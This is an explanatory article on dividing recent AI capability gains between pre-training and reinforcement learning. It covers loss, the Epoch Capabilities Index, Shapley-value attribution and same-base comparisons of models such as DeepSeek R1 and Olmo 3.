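# Measuring how much of recent AI progress comes from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning

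## How a frontier model is trained and how its ability is scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer first trains it on a vast amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software. Every stage changes the same numbers inside the network, called weights, so a test of the finished model measures their combined effect.

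GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, solves about 1% of the problems in a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solves 87%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many such tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. Between the two releases, OpenAI trained new base models, began using reinforcement learning on a large scale and let its models work far longer before answering. It is difficult to tell how much each change contributed to the 24-point gain.

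### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and has usually been the largest stage. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI trained its downloadable gpt-oss models on trillions of tokens, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

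*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pre-training as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent here because a program that predicts the next token well needs few bits to store it. According to Pachocki, most other techniques harness the intelligence that pre-training creates.

In mid-training, developers continue the next-token training used in pre-training, but on data selected to be rich in mathematics, code or worked reasoning. The resulting model is still a base-like predictor, but is better prepared for the tasks that follow. The boundary between pre-training and mid-training depends largely on how a company labels its own runs.

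All training after pre-training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example requests paired with good responses, and adjusts its weights towards reproducing those responses token by token. After SFT, the model answers questions in the expected form.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a supplied answer. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The reward can come from a second network trained on human comparisons of answers, or from an automatic check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or a suite of tests for a program. Developers call RL that uses automatic checks RL with verifiable rewards. The tasks, tools and scoring rule together make up an RL environment. Large amounts of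 RL produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

In practice, developers do not always follow this order. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces how the recipes have changed. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used SFT, then trained a reward model, then applied RL. For R1, released in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek first applied RL directly to a base model, without SFT, and used the result to seed reasoning behaviour in the main run. That run consisted of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, RL, more fine-tuning on a filtered selection of the model's own outputs, and a final round of RL. By 2026 several developers were training a separate specialist model for each domain, then merging the specialists into one model by training it to learn from all of them. In recipes like these, text generated by one RL-trained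 model becomes fine-tuning data for another, so a gain that RL first produced is counted as a gain from SFT in the second model.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives a rough division of labour: pre-training supplies knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets the model apply it. This is a useful first approximation, but much of it depends on whether RL only gives access to what the base model already holds, which is disputed.

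### Gains from longer thinking

Part of a model's score comes from inference compute, the computing spent while the model answers, rather than from training. A user can often raise or lower this compute with a setting. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, on the mock AIME with different limits on thinking tokens. The model solved 22% of the problems with no thinking, 47% with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, 53% with about 32,000, and 58% with about 64,000. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 36% with no thinking to 78% with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

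The same settings add less to a model's ECI score than these jumps suggest, about three points for the older model and a little over four for the newer, because long thinking helps more on competition mathematics than on most of the index's other tests. The gain also depends on training, since a model learns to make good use of a long chain of thought largely through RL. Comparing a thinking model with a non-thinking one therefore measures the combined effect of RL and longer thinking.

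### Pre-training loss

The progress of the first stage has a measure of its own. Take a text that the developer kept out of training, note the probability that the base model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. For a text with $N$ tokens to predict, the pre-training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

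Raschka's example sentence is "I really like chocolate". We treat each word as one token and score the last three. A base model might give "really" a probability of 1/2 after "I", "like" 1/4 after "I really", and "chocolate" 1/8 after "I really like". The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. They add up to 4.159, and dividing by three gives a loss of 1.386.

Raising the constant *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here exactly 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/4, the loss would drop to 1.155 and the perplexity to about 3.2. Either number can be computed from the other, so writers often use the names loosely. "Log-perplexity" is another term for the loss.

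In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) points out that loss is a property of the base model, so RL cannot change it. Loss also measures how well the model predicts, not whether it succeeds at a task. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but no fixed rule converts a given fall in loss into a number of problems solved.

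### One score from many benchmarks

Finished models need a different measure of ability. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, usually stops being informative within one to three years. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, which left later models almost no room to improve. It scored close to zero on the mock AIME, so that test alone could hardly have distinguished it from a weaker model.

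The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that can place pupils on one scale although they sat different exams. Each model receives a capability $C_m$. Each benchmark receives a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which expresses how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]\big)$$

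where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 130 should score about 12% and one at 150 about 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit the observed results best.

The index can put models on one scale because the sets of benchmarks they were tested on overlap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 need not share any informative benchmarks, as long as models of intermediate strength were tested on both the easier and the harder ones. One version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, roughly a fifth of all possible pairings. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short reference note, lists this tolerance for missing results among the index's main advantages.

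The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ten-point gaps at different places on the scale are equivalent only in how the formula treats them. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 144 in one version and 147 in Epoch AI's later trend data, where its 90% interval ran from 145.3 to 148.5. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence, and a comparison should take both scores from the same version. A high score also doesn't guarantee good practical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work tasks. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

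Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, an analysis by a statistical consultant, reports that the company first published the AECI with its Claude Mythos Preview model, using Epoch AI's method with internal benchmarks added. Outsiders cannot rerun those benchmarks, and the set of evaluations has changed. The same consultant's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that the values for older models shifted slightly.

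The two scales look alike, so they are easy to confuse. The table shows one version of the ECI beside the AECI values from Kaplan's post, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Model | ECI (Epoch AI) | AECI (Kaplan, via oaoage) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136 | 137 |
| o1 | 141 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 144 | 149 |

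Both indices rank the five models in the same order, but the gain from GPT-4o to o3 is 16 points on one and 22 on the other. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses the AECI scores of these two models to argue that much of the gain came from RL, since the models had roughly the same pre-training loss. Both indices support the direction of that argument, but the size of the gain in points depends on the index.

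### From GPT-4 to the end of 2026

Until about 2024, developers usually made models stronger by pre-training larger networks on more text, and they used post-training mainly to make the models usable. Lawmakers also planned on the assumption that stronger models would come from more pre-training. By January 2025, Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach might be "hitting a wall", while companies turned to having models reason at the time of use (*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, 2025).

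That turn had become public in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Epoch AI calculates that the highest ECI score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. RL may not explain the whole difference because, as Epoch AI cautions, heavier RL, more inference compute and models that produce reasoning tokens before they answer all arrived within a few months of one another. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar one only in late 2025.

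In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and a marked improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) dates the change to February 2026 and finds that loss fell about seven times faster afterwards. An estimate of how much progress comes from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning may therefore be right for 2024 but wrong for 2026, so any estimate should state the period it covers.

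### Why forecasters want the division

Pre-training requires text and long runs on large clusters of chips, while RL requires tasks, reliable ways of scoring attempts, and a great deal of computing to generate those attempts. Lambert reproduces figures from one production run at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, and the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Forecasters who know which stage is producing the gains can track the supply of what that stage requires.

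They may also run short at different times. Lambert cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and shares of computing don't measure shares of progress. But the share for post-training and RL grows elevenfold in under three years, and from 55% it cannot even double. If most of the recent gain came from moving computing into RL, there is little left to move, and further growth in RL has to come from larger total computing budgets or better methods.

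The cost of use also differs. A developer pays for a training run once, although a larger network also costs more to operate, whereas longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. If progress since 2024 had come mostly from ever longer thinking, rising bills would eventually slow it. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of it probably came from elsewhere. In a comment on it, a reader proposes checking whether the cost of running models on a set of tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete.

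Since November 2026, the split between pre-training and RL has also had a direct use in policy. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Models could still improve through RL and longer thinking under such a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists this among its weaknesses, but they still judge that the proposal would do some good. How much good depends on how fast models improve while their loss stays fixed, which Ivanov set out to estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A limit on loss would slow progress considerably if pre-training accounts for most of the recent gain, but only slightly if RL does.

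## Deciding what is to be divided, and the arithmetic of dividing it

Whether pre-training accounts for most of the recent gain depends partly on the models and partly on how an analyst frames the question. The analyst has to choose two models, an ability to score them on, and an alternative to compare them with, and decide whether to explain a model's present ability or how much it grew over a year. Two analysts who make these choices differently can reach opposite answers even if they agree on every score.

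### Choices to make before measuring

The choice of models to compare can by itself change a share several times over. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) divides improvements in perplexity between better pre-training algorithms and larger models and datasets. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but about 5% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 (the network design behind today's language models) to GPT-2 a year later. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found shares from 25% to 71%, depending on the pair. These ranges reflect differences between the pairs rather than margins of error, because developers scaled up faster in some periods than in others.

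RL also helps with some abilities much more than with others. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, it found large gains on the mock AIME but hardly any on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. A share calculated from mathematics scores therefore applies only to progress in mathematics. An index such as the ECI covers more abilities, but a share calculated from it depends on its mix of benchmarks.

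An effect is a difference from some alternative, which philosophers call the counterfactual. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the efficacy of a cause $C$ for an effect $E$ as

$$E(C\ \&\ W_1) - E(C_0\ \&\ W_0)$$

Here $C_0$ is the alternative level of the cause, and $W_1$ and $W_0$ are the background conditions, which the analyst should keep as alike as possible. For RL, $C_0$ could be no RL at all, which gives the value of the whole training stage, or last year's RL, which gives only the value of the latest improvements to it. The background includes the base model, the limit on thinking and the software around the model.

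The last choice is whether to divide a model's score or the yearly rate at which scores rise. Suppose a developer introduces RL and gains 20 points, then applies the same RL to every later base model and gains 20 points each time. RL accounts for 20 points of each later model's score, but none of the growth from one of those models to the next.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) describes a similar case within pre-training. It considers a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, each trained with more compute than the last. These models are always twice as compute-efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, the same models become 63% more efficient every year, because the transformer's advantage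 over the LSTM grows with scale.

### Two bases, with and without RL

Two base models and two RL settings are enough to show the main difficulty. Suppose four models get these scores out of 100 on one test:

| | No RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 40 | 60 |
| New base | 50 | 85 |

The total gain is 45 points, from 40 to 85. An analyst who changes the base model first credits pre-training with 10 points (40 to 50) and RL with 35 (50 to 85). An analyst who adds RL first credits RL with 20 points (40 to 60) and pre-training with 25 (60 to 85). Pre-training's share of the gain is 22% under the first method and 56% under the second.

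"Order" here means the order in which the analyst makes the changes on paper. In both models with RL, pre-training came before RL. Changing the order of the training stages can change the scores. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports, for instance, that RL with verifiable rewards can produce a much stronger model but make it harmful to later use on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's feedback on its own attempts. "With RL" in the table therefore has to stand for one complete recipe with its stages in a fixed order.

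The two accounts differ because RL adds 20 points to the old base and 35 to the new one. The difference, 15 points, is the interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the standard formula, used for patients who receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. With the new base as one treatment and RL as the other, it becomes

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = 85 - 50 - 60 + 40 = 15$$

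Starting from 40, the new base alone adds 10 points and RL alone adds 20. Together they add another 15 that neither produces alone.

Ignoring the interaction leads to two common errors. One is to credit each change with everything the final model would lose without it. This gives pre-training 25 points and RL 35, a total of 60 when there are only 45 to explain. The claims "RL added 35 points" and "pre-training added 25 points" can therefore both be true of the same 45-point gain. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributed to several causes can add up to more than 100%. The opposite error is to credit each change only with what it does alone, which leaves 15 points unexplained.

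### The Shapley split

The Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games, deals with order by averaging over all possible orders:

$$\text{pre-training} = \frac{10 + 25}{2} = 17.5 \qquad \text{RL} = \frac{20 + 35}{2} = 27.5$$

The two parts add up to 45, so their shares are 39% and 61%. Crediting each change with what it adds alone plus half of the interaction gives the same parts, 10 + 7.5 and 20 + 7.5.

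Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this rule has together. The contributions add up exactly to the total, and they do not depend on the order in which the analyst removes the factors. A factor that never affects the outcome gets zero. Finally, the rule is linear, so rescaling the outcome rescales every contribution by the same factor. For $n$ factors, the contribution of factor $j$ is

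$$C_j = \sum_{s\,\not\ni\, j} \frac{|s|!\,(n-|s|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(s \cup \{j\}) - f(s)\big]$$

where $s$ runs over every set of the other factors, $|s|$ is the number of factors in the set, and $f(s)$ is the score with only those factors present. With two factors, both weights are one half. If longer thinking becomes a third factor, there are eight combinations to score and six orders to average. What a factor adds when it comes first has a weight of one third, as does what it adds when it comes last. Its two possible additions in the middle position have a weight of one sixth each.

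The number of combinations doubles with every extra factor, so Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping factors to save work. But grouping can change how much credit each factor gets. Suppose a model can solve a problem only if it has a new pre-trained base, RL and longer thinking. Pre-training gets a third of the credit if the analyst counts the three factors separately, but half if the analyst groups RL with longer thinking.

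The Shapley value is a convention for dividing the interaction between pre-training and reinforcement learning. It is a sensible choice when there is no reason to count either one first, but it adds no evidence about how the models work. An analyst who reports 39% for pre-training should also report the range from 22% to 56%, which shows how much the answer depends on the convention.

### Comparing with last year's RL

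The table so far compares RL with no RL. To explain one year's progress, it needs another column:

| | No RL | Last year's RL | This year's RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| New base | 50 | 78 | 85 |

Last year's product, the old base with last year's RL, scored 55. This year's product scores 85, so the gain is 30 points. Changing the base adds 23 points with last year's RL and 25 with this year's. Improving the RL adds 5 points on the old base and 7 on the new one. The Shapley split is 24 points for pre-training and 6 for RL.

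Pre-training's share has risen from 39% to 80%, although none of the original four scores has changed. A reader needs the comparison with no RL to learn what RL has contributed since developers introduced it, and the comparison with last year's product to learn what drove the past year's progress. The new base adds only 10 points when neither model has any RL, so the 80% does not mean that better pre-training would have achieved much without RL. With last year's RL, the new base's advantage is 23 points, but most of that is interaction between pre-training and RL, which the comparison with last year's product credits to pre-training.

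### Scores near the top of a test

Now take a test on which the old base scores 50%, either change alone raises the score to 80%, and both together raise it to 94%. In percentage points the interaction is negative:

$$94 - 80 - 80 + 50 = -16$$

Each change adds 30 points alone but only 14 after the other. The first change brings the model to 80%, so the second can add at most 20 points. The smaller gain therefore doesn't prove that their effects overlap.

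Log-odds allow for this ceiling. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.386 and 94% becomes 2.752. On this scale, each change adds 1.386 alone and 1.365 after the other. The interaction is only −0.02, so the two changes contribute almost independently and the order hardly matters.

Ratios of success rates give yet another result, an interaction of $(94 \times 50)/(80 \times 80) = 0.73$, where 1 would mean none. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Finding an interaction on one scale is therefore weak evidence that two changes help or hinder each other.

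Using log-odds can also make the interaction a larger share of the gain. If the scores of 40, 50, 60 and 85 in the first table are percentages, the interaction in log-odds is 0.92 out of a total gain of 2.14, or 43%, compared with 33% in points. The Shapley split barely changes, with pre-training's share rising from 39% to 41%.

If each of two changes raises the score both with and without the other, some stretching of the scale will remove the interaction between them. An analyst therefore needs a reason for choosing the scale that does not depend on the result. If a change helps one base and harms the other, no stretching can remove the interaction, because stretching never changes which of two scores is higher.

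### What each unit measures

Analysts of AI progress mostly use four units. Each can make a gain look larger or smaller than it would in another.

| Unit | What a gain means | What the unit can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark points | The model solves more of the problems | Lack of room near 0% or 100% |
| Log-odds | Successes grow relative to failures | Errors in the test, which weigh heavily near 100% |
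| ECI points | The model moves up a scale fitted to many tests | Which abilities improved |
| Compute-equivalent gain | More training compute would have had the same effect | Whether anyone could carry out that training |

Log-odds are a problem near the top of a test because they give small changes in score a lot of weight. A rise from 98% to 99% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, roughly as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. On a test of 100 problems, one error in the answer key could produce the rise from 98% to 99%.

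Each extra ECI point raises the log-odds of a model's expected score on a benchmark by that benchmark's slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, the rise from 50% to 80% corresponds to 1.386/0.2, or 6.9 ECI points. The conversion relies on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. A different curve would change the distances between models and could change the interaction.

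To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of one family of models against their pre-training compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divides that amount by the compute used to pre-train the model's non-reasoning counterpart. By this method, the gain for early reasoning models was equivalent to roughly ten times more pre-training compute. There may not be enough text to actually carry out the equivalent training run. The figure also includes the benefit of longer thinking.

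A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that RL works well or that pre-training works badly. Suppose RL raises the log-odds on a test by 1.386. If ten times more pre-training compute would have done the same, the gain is tenfold. If ten times more would have produced only half that increase, the gain is a hundredfold, even though RL raised the score by the same amount.

Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an analyst has to use their logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total. Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. The product is 22 billion, or 10.3 powers of ten. The growth in compute accounts for six of those powers, or 58% of the total.

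Multiplying gains also assumes that they don't interact. Gundlach and colleagues measured several pre-training improvements separately on small models. The product of the separate gains was a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but the improvements combined gave only 7.9-fold. The size of a gain can also vary with the performance level at which it is measured. In the same team's scaling experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower, more demanding one.

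### Whether a share means anything

Some critics would reject any attempt to divide the credit between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks does not measure what each contributed. Lewontin thinks it is even more absurd to ask how much of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and how much to water.

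RL can reinforce successful attempts only if the model sometimes succeeds, which depends on what it learned beforehand. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that models that could reliably perform every step of a task sometimes failed to improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, RL produced substantial gains. Qu concludes that whether RL teaches new abilities or amplifies old ones depends on the state of the base model.

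The objection is correct in an extreme case. Suppose the old base scores 0 with or without RL, and the new base scores 0 without RL and 60 with it. The whole gain comes from the interaction between the new base and RL. The Shapley value gives each change 30 points, but it would split the gain equally between any two causes that achieve nothing separately. The equal split comes from the symmetry of the rule, and there is no further fact about which change contributed more.

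Northcott replies that the effect of a specified change can be measured even when causes are entangled. In his example, a corn plant from the most expensive of three strains, grown with the best of three fertilisers, reaches 145 cm. Without genes, or without an environment to grow in, there would be no plant, so by that comparison each accounts for the full 145 cm. But compared with the average of the other two options in each case, the best fertiliser adds 45 cm and the most expensive strain adds only 7.5 cm. A farmer can use these figures to decide what to buy, though the better purchase might be different if other strains and fertilisers were on sale.

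Lewontin also criticised the usual statistical workaround, which is to divide the variation in height within a population instead of the height of one plant. The result then depends on which plants are in the population. The same caution applies to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which uses the Shapley value to divide the variation in 793 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test. It separates the effects of scale, shared algorithmic progress and differences between companies. This explains why some models in the set score higher than others. If every model had received the same RL, RL would explain none of the variation, however many points it had added to each model's score.

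For two language models, the farmer's question becomes what a particular change to one stage would do while the other stays fixed. In the three-column table, this year's RL adds 35 points to the new base compared with no RL, but only 7 compared with last year's RL. With this year's RL in place, the new base adds 25 points compared with the old one. Removing RL altogether would therefore lower the score more than going back to the old base would, while going back to last year's RL would lower it less. Measuring each difference requires only two models. To measure the 35 points, for example, an analyst needs scores for only the new base and the model the developer made from it.

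## Comparing models built on the same pre-trained base

The most direct way to measure what the later stages of training add is to subtract the base model's score from the finished model's. The two models share their pre-training, so better pre-training cannot explain the difference. The method works best when the developer publishes the base model, the finished model and the steps between them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not do this for their leading models. Two open projects show what the method can measure when all of these are public.

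### DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose weights it had released in December 2024. It described both in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. *Nature* published a longer version that September, with scores for the intermediate models.

R1-Zero is the simpler case, because DeepSeek trained it from the base with RL alone. The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and automatic checks scored its answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% at the start of RL to 71.0% at the end according to the January paper, or 77.9% according to the later version. The RL run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.7 million used for pre-training.

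The gain was far smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where the base scored 87.1% and R1-Zero 88.8%. The base's high MMLU score left little room for improvement, but this explains little of the difference, since R1-Zero gained 2.95 in log-odds on the AIME and only 0.16 on MMLU. RL on problems with checkable answers taught the model to work through hard mathematics but gave it few new facts.

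A base model may not answer a question at all, so DeepSeek put five solved examples before each MMLU question when it tested the base. R1-Zero needed no examples. On the AIME, a base model gets no credit for finding the right number if it doesn't present it in the expected form. Some of the rise from 15.6% may therefore come from learning how to present an answer, and a different prompt could have given a different starting score.

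R1 itself alternated fine-tuning and RL, with two rounds of each. The first fine-tuning used only a few thousand worked solutions. For the second, DeepSeek had the RL-trained model write about 600,000 solutions and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. The final round of RL covered general helpfulness as well as reasoning. The table gives the score after the first fine-tuning, the points each later stage added, and the final score.

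| Test | After first fine-tuning | First RL | Second fine-tuning | Final RL | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | +15.0 | +4.1 | +1.7 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | +6.0 | +1.1 | +1.3 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.1 | +4.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 74.1 | +9.7 | −0.7 | +0.9 | 84.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 6.7 | +18.9 | +19.2 | +8.5 | 53.3 |
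| IFEval (following instructions) | 71.7 | +0.3 | +6.1 | +5.2 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chat answers) | 50.1 | +5.7 | +6.3 | +25.5 | 87.6 |

The first round of RL raised scores most in mathematics, science and programming, and almost not at all in following instructions. The final round raised scores most in chat, where its rewards came partly from models of human preference. Small changes in score mean little. For example, the 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so the final round's change of 1.7 points is about half a problem.

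The AIME row also shows that crediting each stage with the points gained during it can be misleading. The base scored 15.6%, the two rounds of fine-tuning added 47.5 points, and the two rounds of RL added 16.7, so by this method RL accounts for 26% of the gain. Yet R1-Zero gained 62.3 points on the same base with RL alone.

The two results are compatible because much of what R1 learned through fine-tuning came from RL on other models. DeepSeek prepared the first few thousand worked solutions partly from R1-Zero's output. For the second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of continuing from the previous model, and trained it on the 800,000 examples, most of which an RL-trained model had written. The "+4.1" in the table is therefore the difference between two models that both started from the base, and the new model learned from the examples the ability that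 the first round of RL had produced.

Another DeepSeek experiment compared RL with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained one copy by RL for more than 10,000 steps. That copy solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME. A second copy, fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples with no RL of its own, solved 72.6%. A same-base comparison would correctly attribute the second copy's gain to post-training, but it would not show that the gain depended on RL performed on a much larger model with a different base.

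The measured gain also depends on the starting model. DeepSeek also sold an ordinary chat model made from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME. R1 is 64.2 percentage points ahead of the base but only 40.6 ahead of the chat model. The smaller figure excludes the chat model's own gains after pre-training, including some reasoning that DeepSeek had distilled into it from an early R1-series model.

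### Olmo 3

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Olmo 3 is more open than R1 because Ai2 published the training data and code as well as the weights after each stage. The 32-billion-parameter Think model went through pre-training, mid-training and training on longer documents, followed by three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RL with verifiable rewards. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

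| Test | After fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.6 | 83.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 85.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | −3.3 | +8.4 | 89.0 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 | −2.6 | +13.2 | 47.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of chat answers) | 69.1 | +9.5 | −4.4 | 74.2 |

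RL added 1.8 points in mathematics here, compared with 15 in the first RL round of R1. But before Olmo's own RL began, the model had already learned much of what other companies' models had gained through RL, so the smaller gain doesn't show that RL matters little for mathematics. Ai2's fine-tuning data contained long worked solutions by R1 and by QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, both of which had learned to reason through RL. For DPO, Ai2 took the better answers from one Qwen model and the worse ones from a much smaller one. Olmo's RL still improved instruction following a good deal. The fine-tuned model was weaker there, and the RL environments included instructions that a program could check.

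How much RL adds also depends on how long it runs. Ai2 continued the same RL run for another three weeks and released the result in December 2025 as Olmo 3.1. The extra training added more than 5 points on the AIME and more than 20 on IFBench. The small RL gains in the table are therefore partly due to when Ai2 stopped the original run.

Open projects also show that analysts can disagree about which model counts as the base. Mid-training raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, from 24.1% to 67.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Those 43 points count as gains from later stages if the analyst takes the model before mid-training as the base, and as part of the base if the analyst takes the model after it. Most developers publish only one base model, usually the one after mid-training, and Olmo 3's mid-training data already included worked reasoning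 from other models.

### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind their products, so outsiders cannot score them. Kaplan's post allows a weaker comparison by plotting pre-training loss and AECI for the same models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), and they match those in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) apart from rounding.

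| Model | Released | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude models' lower losses do not mean that they predict text better.

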